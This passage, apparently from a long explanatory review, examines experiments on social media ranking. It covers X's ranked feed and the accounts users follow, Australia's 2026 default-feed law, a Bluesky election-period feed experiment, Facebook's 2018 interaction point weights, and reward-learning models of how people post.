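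It also doesn't show that the ranker learned to steer users by changing their minds, as in Stuart Russell's argument about recommenders. A system that only promoted popular posts could have had the same effect on opinion by accident.

### Accounts that stay when the ranking goes

Gauthier and colleagues think that turning the ranking on has a different effect from turning it off because of the accounts people follow. A user who likes a stranger's posts in the ranked feed may follow that account. If the user later turns the ranking off, the chronological feed will still include everything the account posts.

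Suppose someone follows 20 friends and news outlets that each post five times a day, so their chronological feed has 100 posts a day. They switch to the ranked feed, which shows them three political activists who each post 20 times a day, and they follow all three. When they return to the chronological feed, 60 of the day's 160 posts, more than a third, come from the activists, because turning off the ranking doesn't undo the follows it led to.

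The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants were following at the end of the study. People whose ranking had been switched on followed a larger number of conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and conservative activists (by 0.18), but not of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

The extension provided a more direct check, because it saved the chronological feed even for people who were using the ranked one. After seven weeks of ranking, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. No such difference existed at the start. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had not begun on the chronological feed, so the size of the increase is very uncertain (95% confidence interval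 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points).

This is good evidence that ranking changes whom people follow. It is weaker evidence that the new follows changed people's opinions, since they were also reading the ranked feed itself for seven weeks. A better test would switch the ranking on for one group, switch it off after a couple of months and see whether opinions moved back. If the changes in opinion lasted only among people who had followed new accounts, the explanation would be much more convincing.

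The mechanism could reconcile the two experiments. Meta's participants had already added friends and followed pages while using ranked feeds, so they resembled the X users whose ranking was switched off, and neither group changed its attitudes. On this reading, the Meta study measured what happens when people stop using a ranked feed, not the effects the feed had already had on them.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this account fairly well, because leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, quitting during the 2020 election lowered people's reported support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

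The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to which accounts people follow. The Meta study mostly measured polarisation, which didn't change on X even when the ranking was switched on. X is a more political platform than Instagram, and its ranking favoured one side. Switching the ranking on for new Facebook users might have done nothing either. Nobody has run that experiment, and it would be hard to find enough people who had avoided Facebook's ranking.

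### The quarter who had already opted out

All the evidence that ranking changes opinions comes from the 1,206 people who began on X's chronological feed. They had chosen that feed themselves, because X gave everyone the ranked feed by default. They were slightly older than the other participants and used X more often. They were also more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%).

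These differences don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, the pattern remained. They also used these traits to predict who was likely to have started on the chronological feed. People's responses depended on the feed they had actually been using, not on whether they fitted this profile.

But a survey can't measure everything that leads someone to turn off a ranked feed. People who like to control what they read might also react more strongly when they lose that control. If so, switching the ranking on would affect this minority more than it would affect most users. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out.

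Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The result is therefore best read as specific to X in 2023, when the ranking boosted conservative posts and some of the people who saw them were open to them. X has since changed its ranker.

### Australia's choice of default feed

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government released a draft law that would require online services to prevent foreseeable harm. Under the draft, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or shows only the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

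The default matters because many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return to recommendations each time someone opens the app. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows a football club to learn when its matches start, and also watches a few clips from foreign clubs. Such clips can fill the opening screen even when the person only wants to check a kick-off time. Under the new rules, the user's choice of feed should still apply the next day.

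Campaigners wanted the government to go further. Most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, with recommendations off until a user turns them on, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). Anika Wells, the communications minister, instead chose a pop-up that asks people to decide (Rintoul, *Social media laws*).

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), the government needed the Greens' support in the Senate. The Greens' amendments raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to as much as 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a blank cheque for political censorship and promised to repeal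 it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador also objected, arguing that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. These objections apply more to the wider duty to prevent harm than to the choice of feed, which doesn't remove any content from a platform.

Australians don't have the new choice yet. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the duty of care, and the Act leaves the details of the feed choice to the minister. Her department is consulting on rules for which services must offer it and how the controls should work. GeekRadar notes that the plan also doesn't specify how posts in the feed of followed accounts will be ordered. A platform might therefore be able to rank that feed by predicted engagement, even though it would leave out strangers' posts.

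The X experiment suggests that the notice could matter more for new users than for existing ones. Someone who has spent years on a ranked feed will keep following the accounts it introduced, while someone who joins at 16 and declines recommendations will have to find accounts in other ways, such as through friends or search. This is an extrapolation, because most of the people who began on X's chronological feed were not new to the platform.

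The Rundown's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* rightly notes that nobody has shown that a choice of feed reduces addiction or exposure to harmful posts. The best argument for it at present is therefore that people should be able to decide for themselves. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that Teach Us Consent, the group behind the Australian campaign, is now asking the British government to make recommendations opt-in.

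### The right to a feed without profiling in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour.

A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological or limited to accounts the user follows. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it showed videos that were popular locally and around the world. Such a feed ignores the user's own clicks but still depends on everybody else's, so it suits people who object to being tracked but may not help those who are tired of posts designed to attract attention. The Australian plan restricts the default feed to followed accounts, but this doesn't in itself limit what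 data the app collects.

### Instagram's warning

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told Australian journalists on 10 September that people who turn off its recommendation system have a worse time. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claims that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. Mosseri said that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed, and that users miss more of what they want to see.

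As with Kleinberg and colleagues' bowl of chips, the fall in engagement shows very little about what users want. Constantin adds that many supporters of the Australian law see heavy use itself as the harm, so Mosseri was giving them evidence that the law would work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, likewise suggests that less scrolling could be good for people, even if it costs the platforms money.

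"As much as 50%" describes the largest fall, and Constantin's report doesn't give the average or explain how Instagram measured it. In the 2020 experiment, Instagram users with a chronological feed spent only about a tenth less time on the app. Instagram has changed since then, and engagement may fall more than time spent, but most people would probably not halve their use.

Mosseri's point about satisfaction is more important, and Constantin's criticism doesn't address it. If people say they like the app less without ranking, it is harder to argue that ranking merely exploits them. But in the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users rated ranked tweets barely higher than chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing in either direction, although an app can annoy people without making them less happy with their lives.

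Mosseri is probably right about brands, since the accounts that post most are rarely friends. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and that turning off the ranking won't immediately change their habits. Users may also have followed hundreds of accounts, such as shops, without expecting to read all their posts, because the ranker hid most of them. A short test of a chronological feed ends before either the professional accounts or the users have had time to adjust.

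The average effect of switching off the ranking may also differ from the effect on people who choose to switch it off. If Instagram switched it off for a random group, the average would include many people who would never have asked for that. Those who do ask may be much happier with the result. Instagram could find out by surveying people before and after they choose a feed, and comparing them with similar people who wanted the same feed but had to wait for it.

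### What people say and what they choose

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans said they wanted a chronological feed, 26% wanted an algorithmic one, and 28% chose neither. Among the heaviest users, more wanted the algorithmic feed (44%) than the chronological one (38%).

These are stated preferences, and they may not predict how much people would engage with each feed, which is what matters to a platform. People may favour a chronological feed partly because "chronological" sounds fair and "algorithm" has a bad name. They may also imagine news from their friends and forget about the posts from brands. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less when given such a feed.

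A poll taken at one moment can't show why heavy users answered as they did. People who enjoy ranked feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may get people used to ranked feeds. People who dislike ranked feeds may also have cut down or left, which would make the remaining heavy users look more content.

Heavy users have a disproportionate influence on the engagement figures that companies watch. Suppose eight people use an app for 15 minutes a day and two use it for three hours. The two heavy users account for 360 of the 480 minutes, or 75%. If they like the ranked feed and the other eight prefer a chronological one, total time will mostly reflect the wishes of a fifth of the users. This could be one reason why polls and engagement figures disagree, even if everybody answers the poll honestly and uses the feed they like.

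People's existing feed settings are also hard to interpret. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 24% were using X's chronological feed before the experiment, about half the share of Americans who say they prefer one. Some of the other 76% must have wanted the ranked feed, but others may not have noticed the setting or cared enough to change it. The choice of the 24% is more informative because they had to change the default.

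Australia's notice could provide better evidence, since platforms will have to put the question to every adult user. How much better will depend largely on how the rules treat people who close the pop-up without answering. If they keep the recommendations by default, a low number of refusals will again reflect both preference and indifference. If they have to choose before they can continue, the count will show how many people want each feed when neither is the default. A second count six months later would show how many were still happy with their choice.

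## Bluesky: three rankings compared during an election

In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, outside researchers could compare a company's ranking with a chronological feed, but they couldn't redesign the ranking to see which parts mattered. Bluesky, a social network much like X, lets outsiders write their own rankings. It publishes its code, and a public stream called the firehose carries every new post, like and comment. Anyone can use the stream to build a feed, and users can choose among thousands. Newcomers see a chronological feed of the accounts they follow until they pick another.

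Brady, Doyle and colleagues used this openness to compare three feeds of their own in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one feed for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. Participants had to open Bluesky twice a day, post or react at least three times a week and answer a survey every Sunday. The researchers also collected about 20 million posts to compare what participants saw with what people on Bluesky were posting.

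*Nature* reviewed the plan before the experiment began and later published the reviews with the researchers' replies. Brady and colleagues first planned to pay people new to Bluesky to open anonymous accounts. A reviewer objected that these participants would have no friends there and no reputation to protect, so the researchers recruited existing users instead.

### How each feed chose its posts

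The engagement feed started with the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and the past week. It then ranked posts higher if they were more similar to ones the participant had liked. This is much simpler than X's ranker, which weighs dozens of predicted reactions.

Unlike Bluesky's default, the chronological feed drew on posts from the whole network, so its contents were close to the overall mix on Bluesky. The comparison therefore shows what ranking by engagement adds to that mix, not what happens when someone goes back to seeing only the accounts they follow.

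The researchers called their redesigned feed "diversified extremity". It began with the engagement feed's choices and changed the order of political posts in three ways:

- It demoted posts by "super-posters", accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours. This is roughly the most active 1%, and the count starts again each day.
- It demoted toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make someone leave a discussion.
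- It promoted constructive posts, which make specific or well-reasoned points without provocation.

A language model classified posts as political or not, and Google's Perspective software estimated how likely each post was to be toxic or constructive. The rule for identifying super-posters doesn't depend on what an account posts about, so a newspaper that posted six stories on election night could count as one.

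In a pilot in May 2024, the team used only toxicity and constructiveness. If T and C are the estimated probabilities that a post is toxic and constructive, the pilot's formula was

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

The fraction is a weighted average between 0.965 and 1.02, so it changes a post's score only slightly. One of the researchers' sample posts, an insult aimed at a journalist, has a T of 0.823 and a C of 0.146, which multiplies its score by 0.973. Another, an argument for a universal basic income, has a T of 0.015 and a C of 0.743, which multiplies its score by 1.019. If the insult had 1,000 likes, the argument would need about 734 to get the same score.

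Even this small adjustment changed the top of the feed. Toxic posts fell from 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts to 2.8% of the top 250 after re-ranking, close to their 2.9% share of all the posts collected. Constructive posts rose from 0.9% to 2.0%. These differences are only three or four posts in 250, so the pilot showed that the method could work but not how well.

The feed's original name was "representative diversification". A reviewer pointed out that a random sample of posts would be more representative, and the researchers agreed to rename it. They had meant a feed that represents the people on a platform, most of whom post little, rather than everything posted.

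### What the feeds contained

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had 24 political posts in every 100, a 57.3% increase would mean about 38 in the engagement feed.

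Much of the toxicity came from accounts that participants didn't follow. At its peak, 15.8% of the posts they saw from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10% of those from accounts they followed. Posts from accounts they didn't follow had reached the feed because they were popular across Bluesky. The researchers conclude that this popularity amplified toxic posts more than each participant's own history did.

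The redesigned feed contained fewer toxic, moralising, negative and political posts than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. A reviewer thought this was close to a check that the feed worked as designed, since the researchers had designed it to demote toxic posts. Brady and colleagues replied that a post can be moral or emotional without being toxic, as in an ashamed apology or a call to join a protest. This fairly defends the moral and emotional results, but the fall in toxic posts was largely due to the design. Kellogg Insight is therefore misleading when it says that the feed reduced divisive posts without specific instructions to moderate content.

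The redesigned feed was supposed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. The researchers found two likely reasons. First, about 10% of the posts labelled constructive also expressed outrage, typically by giving a reasoned argument and then condemning someone, and the engagement feed amplified outrage. Second, super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones, so demoting super-posters removed some of both.

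The first classifier for posts about social groups agreed with human coders' labels only 62% of the time. The researchers replaced it with one that reached 80% and analysed those posts again.

### What people believed about everyone else

Compared with people who had the chronological feed, people with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. The researchers had predicted this. But the engagement feed also made toxic posts seem less common and less acceptable, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

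The next table compares the engagement feed with the chronological one. All rows except the last use 100-point scales. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two feeds had the same effect.

| Engagement feed minus chronological feed | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of political posts on Bluesky | −3.2 (p < 0.001) | −1.0 (p = 0.38) |
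| Estimated share of toxic posts on Bluesky | −3.8 (p = 0.005) | −1.3 (p = 0.38) |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts | −5.2 (p < 0.001) | −4.8 (p = 0.004) |
| How acceptable participants find toxic posts | −4.2 (p = 0.009) | −4.1 (p = 0.016) |
| Extremity of participants' political views | 0.5 (p = 0.49) | 0.4 (p = 0.59) |
| Logins per week | −0.8 (p = 0.56) | 0.6 (p = 0.65) |

People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but underestimated how tolerant others were of them. After correcting for how often people logged in, the difference between the feeds before the election was 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.3). Northwestern's press release quotes Brady describing this error backwards, but Kellogg Insight and the paper's supplement both support the direction given here. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which may lead readers to conclude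 that the community disapproves.

Before the election, people in all three groups overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by roughly 30 percentage points. They also overestimated the share of political posts. Users of the engagement feed gave lower estimates for both, so they were slightly closer to the truth on those two measures, although the supplement describes the feed as making people's estimates of charged content less accurate.

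Earlier laboratory work had suggested the opposite. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of simulated feeds with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional content about their own political side, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post such content. The results may differ because people in a simulation can judge what is normal only from the feed, while Bluesky users already had impressions of the site and could read the quarrels under a post.

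The redesigned feed partly corrected users' misjudgment of how tolerant others are of toxic posts. Before the election, its users estimated that tolerance 3.4 points higher than engagement-feed users did (p = 0.027). After the election, the difference was 3.1 points (p = 0.059).

A reviewer objected that Brady and colleagues had tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes some false positives likely. They replied that they had registered their main predictions in advance and judged them by the pattern across outcomes. They corrected only the exploratory tests. Registering a prediction doesn't stop chance from producing a significant result, so the 3.4-point difference is weak evidence on its own. There is stronger evidence that the engagement feed affected how acceptable people found toxic posts, because that effect appeared both before and after the election,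 with much smaller p-values.

### What people posted, liked and shared

The feeds did not significantly change whether participants posted, liked, shared or commented on the kinds of content the researchers tracked. Few participants engaged with it at all. A small group of users both wrote most of the extreme posts and reacted to them, and those posts then reached other people's feeds because they were popular.

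This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the feeds could have changed people's behaviour by a third without the experiment detecting it. In response to a reviewer's question, the researchers calculated that for most kinds of content the study could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%.

In a separate analysis of the posts people reacted to, the toxic share was 1.6 percentage points lower with the engagement feed than with the chronological one (p = 0.009), even though the engagement feed contained more toxic posts. So when a feed shows more of something, people don't always react to it more, and a ranker that uses popularity to estimate what everyone wants may be picking up the preferences of a vocal minority.

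### Moving only the hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment that made a narrower change on X, with 1,256 participants, during the same presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds as they visited the site. A language model looked for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content, and the extension moved those posts up for some people and down for others. The extension removed no posts, and one of the researchers told Northeastern University that participants couldn't notice the re-ranking.

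People who saw less of this content ended up about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more ended up about two points cooler. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* equates the shift with at least three years of past change in polarisation. This comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, because national feelings change slowly and tend to stay changed, and a ten-day experiment can't show whether its effect would last a month.

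Switching the whole ranking had produced no such change in Meta's experiment or in the one by Gauthier and colleagues. One likely reason is that a new ranking changes many things at once. Facebook's chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more political ones. If the first change warmed people's feelings about the other party by two points and the second cooled them by two, a survey would show no change. Piccardi and colleagues left most of the feed alone and moved the posts most likely to affect those feelings, so other changes were less likely to hide the effect.

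Timing may matter too, since the experiments that found no effect ran for seven weeks or three months. Milli and colleagues measured hostility straight after people read ranked tweets. If that hostility soon fades, a ten-day experiment could detect an effect that a longer one would not. Running the re-ranking experiment for longer, with surveys at ten days and two months, could separate these explanations.

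The Bluesky team originally planned to make participants' own hostility a main outcome. Reviewers warned that about 530 people per feed would be too few, because an earlier study with 17,635 people had found an effect of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The team then switched to perceptions of hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect with a smaller sample, which suggests that a targeted change can partly compensate for having fewer participants.

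### A left-leaning network and eight unusual weeks

The Bluesky experiment is good evidence that ranking by engagement can amplify outrage and political content, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random and knew exactly how each one worked. The size of the effect is specific to their simple ranker and to Bluesky in late 2024.

Bluesky's users lean left. The researchers argue that this shouldn't matter for the redesigned feed, since it limits the most extreme people on whichever side is present. They may be right, but the experiment couldn't test this on a network where both parties post in similar numbers. On such a network, demoting super-posters might affect one side more if its supporters relied more on a few prolific accounts. A platform could check for this before adopting the rule.

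Only two or three of the eight weeks came after the election. Posts, likes and follows on Bluesky also grew more than tenfold between August and December, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of active accounts, those that had joined since September expressed somewhat more outrage than older ones but no more toxicity. The stronger amplification after the election may therefore be due to new users as well as the election. Comparisons between feeds in the same weeks are more reliable, since all three groups were using the same changing network.

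Dropout is a smaller worry. Of the 1,834 people who ever opened their assigned feed, 1,475 finished the study. Dropout was highest with the chronological feed (21.8%) and lowest with the redesigned one (17.2%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). At a reviewer's request, the researchers repeated the analysis with looser exclusion rules, and their conclusions held.

Like other tests on a small share of users, the experiment also can't show how the people who write posts would adapt.

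### Whether a calmer feed loses users

After the election, people with the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as evidence that reducing toxic content need not spoil the experience. But the difference in enjoyment was an exploratory result, based on the last two or three weeks of the study.

Most platforms also don't optimise for enjoyment. The number of logins didn't differ significantly between the feeds, and the researchers conclude that reducing such content need not lower activity. This is hard to judge because the study required participants to log in at least 14 times a week, which gave even someone bored with the feed a reason to keep opening it.

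The estimate is also too imprecise for a company's purposes. Before the election, the redesigned feed and the engagement feed differed by 0.2 weekly logins, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 either way. That margin is roughly 18% of the 14 required logins, so the study could have missed a loss large enough to alarm any platform. Kuaishou, by comparison, will adopt a new model for a gain of 0.1%.

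There is still reason to expect only a small loss of engagement. The redesigned feed began with posts that people were likely to engage with and left non-political ones alone, so it should lose less engagement than a chronological feed would. A platform could also replace hostile posts with something else people want to read. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a test of five such rankings with users of Facebook, X and Reddit. One added relevant news from varied sources, and another promoted posts with support from both parties.

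Bluesky or X could settle the question by following users for at least several months in an ordinary A/B test that doesn't require anyone to log in. If people with the calmer feed visited less often but enjoyed it more, the company would have to choose between more frequent visits and greater enjoyment.

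## Facebook: how people who post learn what the ranking rewards

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, rather than for a small group as in the Bluesky experiment. The change affected publishers and political parties as well as readers, and internal documents made public in 2021 record how some of them responded.

### Points for likes, comments and reshares

Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to help people interact with friends and family, which research suggested was better for their well-being than passively watching videos. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

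In the Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the documents. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and people had been posting less about their own lives for years.

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a point value and arranged the feed to get as many points as possible. The table shows how the main 2018 values apply to two invented posts, a video of a rescued dog and an attack on a political party.

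| Interaction | Points each | Dog: number | Dog: points | Attack: number | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 60 | 300 | 150 | 750 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 250 | 7,500 |
| **Total** | | **2,200** | **4,000** | **1,100** | **10,550** |

The attack post gets half as many interactions as the dog post but more than twice the points, mostly from comments. As with replies on X, a furious comment counted as much as a kind one. Facebook also adjusted the points based on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

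Facebook set these point values partly by estimating how much each kind of reaction encourages people to post again. According to the American television station KEYT, an internal note described experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. The company used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after each kind of feedback.

### Publishers and parties adapt

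In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching people with its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

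Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the ranking, but Facebook's researchers were hearing similar complaints from politicians. In an internal report from April 2019, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, specifically because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

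A part of the ranking called "downstream MSI" helps to explain why this affected public pages so strongly. According to an internal description quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), when Facebook ranked a newspaper's or politician's post, it gave credit for the chance that the viewer would reshare it and set off reactions among their friends, but not for the chance that the viewer would like it. An article that people valued but didn't reshare would do badly under this rule.

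Attacks on political opponents tend to attract shares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million posts by news outlets and politicians on Facebook and Twitter. People were more likely to share posts about the opposing political side than posts about their own. Words about opponents were linked to an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as the increase linked to negative language in general. The effect was stronger for politicians than for news outlets, so a party that copied the posts that spread best would probably have ended up attacking its rivals more.

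The parties' accounts are still weak evidence of how much effect the change had. They estimated their own behaviour afterwards, and blaming Facebook was convenient for anyone who had turned to attacks. The traffic figures also don't fit the idea that the new ranking simply rewarded outrage. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News compared with the previous six months, but by 46% at the combative right-wing site Breitbart. The new ranking favoured friends over publishers, which may have outweighed any advantage Breitbart gained from provocation. These figures also include visitors who didn't come from Facebook.

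### What Facebook changed

Facebook's researchers first proposed limiting "deep reshares", in which a post reaches people who neither know nor follow its author. They later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its influence on the ranking of posts about health and civic topics, such as politics, reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that he was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it noticeably reduced MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of using engagement for subjects like politics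 had come to outweigh the benefits.

The company also reduced the value of emoji reactions. It had counted each as five likes since 2017, according to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Zuckerberg had suggested that people could use the angry face to show that they disliked a post. An employee later pointed out that, at the time, the ranking treated an angry face as four times as strong a reason as a like to show them more posts like it, according to a copy of the report on the Brazilian site Canal Meio.

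By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and the angry face eventually counted for nothing. A blog summary of the Post's findings, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that cutting the angry face to zero had no effect on engagement. In the example above, with angry reactions at zero and the dog's "love" reactions at two points, the attack would still lead by 8,550 points to 3,700, because the comments count for far more.

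The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defends the original weighting. People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts, and choosing an emoji takes more thought than pressing "like". This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook simply rewarded anger, but it is less convincing for political news, where the mix of reactions was different. About 14 months after the 2018 change, Nieman Lab reported that the tracking company NewsWhip had found "angry" to be the dominant reaction on many pages. NewsWhip had no comparison with an unchanged ranking, and the subjects that drew those reactions might have risen anyway.

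Meta can also point to benefits. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, many of which are older than Facebook. He is surely right, but the internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the change was rewarding the wrong political and news posts.

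### Posting as learning from reward

A publisher can study its figures and change its strategy, but ordinary users may adapt without a strategy, as animals learn to press a lever that delivers food. A user posts, sees how many likes the post gets, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever did well. If people do behave this way, a ranker influences what they post because it determines how many others see each post.

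Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the idea on the timing of posts. Their model balances two costs. Posting often takes effort, while waiting means missing likes. A simple formula with these two parts is

cost = C / t + R × t

where t is the time between posts, C is the effort of making one and R is the average rate at which likes have been arriving. The cost is lowest when t = √(C / R). People should therefore post sooner when likes come in faster, and a 1% rise in the rate of likes should shorten the gap by about 0.5%.

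The researchers analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gap was 8% to 18% shorter. A 1% rise in the rate was associated with a gap 0.18% to 0.41% shorter, somewhat less than the simple formula predicts. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate.

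People also get more likes when they have more to post about, such as a holiday or a garden in bloom, so these records can't prove that likes caused the posting. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when their posts received 0 to 9 likes instead of 10 to 19. This supports the causal claim, although posting memes to strangers for 25 minutes is very different from using Instagram for years.

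Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and half about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. The team trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and used it to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage.

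When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The researchers accounted for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had and the feedback on their other tweets. A scandal that stays in the news for several days could raise both likes and outrage, but the result held when the researchers also accounted for events on particular days.

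The effect is small, and it was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. But a ranker can much more than double a post's feedback by showing it to strangers, and politicians with large followings can see far bigger swings in feedback than ordinary users.

People also learn by watching others. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for the users' own politics. Likes also influenced these users less. They may already have been angrier, so the researchers tested both kinds of learning in two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one.

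At first, participants who had seen mostly outraged tweets chose the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets preferred the neutral one by less than two to one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups came to choose them more often. In the second, participants who saw a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. The same kind of learning could make a network calmer if calm posts earned more likes. But participants had been given an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn this way, but not how often they do so without that incentive.

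Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study that doesn't fit the theory. People whose posts received negative evaluations went on to write worse posts, although simple learning from reward would predict an improvement. People also post for reasons other than approval, such as keeping in touch or expressing themselves.

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, reviewed research on how this learning affects accuracy. Nearly all the users they surveyed said that spreading accurate information was important. But attention-grabbing posts earn likes whether or not they are true, and sharing them can become a habit with enough repetition. Ceylan and Wood recommend adding feedback based on trust, which in their studies reduced misinformation and kept people engaged.

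### How sharing crowds out accurate news

A ranking can favour inaccurate posts even if nobody changes what they write. Germano and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which the supply of news is fixed and nobody is trying to deceive. The model works in five steps:

- A question has a true answer, such as how much good a vaccine does. People's beliefs and the available news items are scattered around it, most of them fairly close.
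- People can see which side an item takes before clicking, and most prefer their own side. They learn how extreme it is only after clicking.
- They like or share an item only if it is close to what they already believe. People with extreme beliefs are more likely to like or share anything at all.
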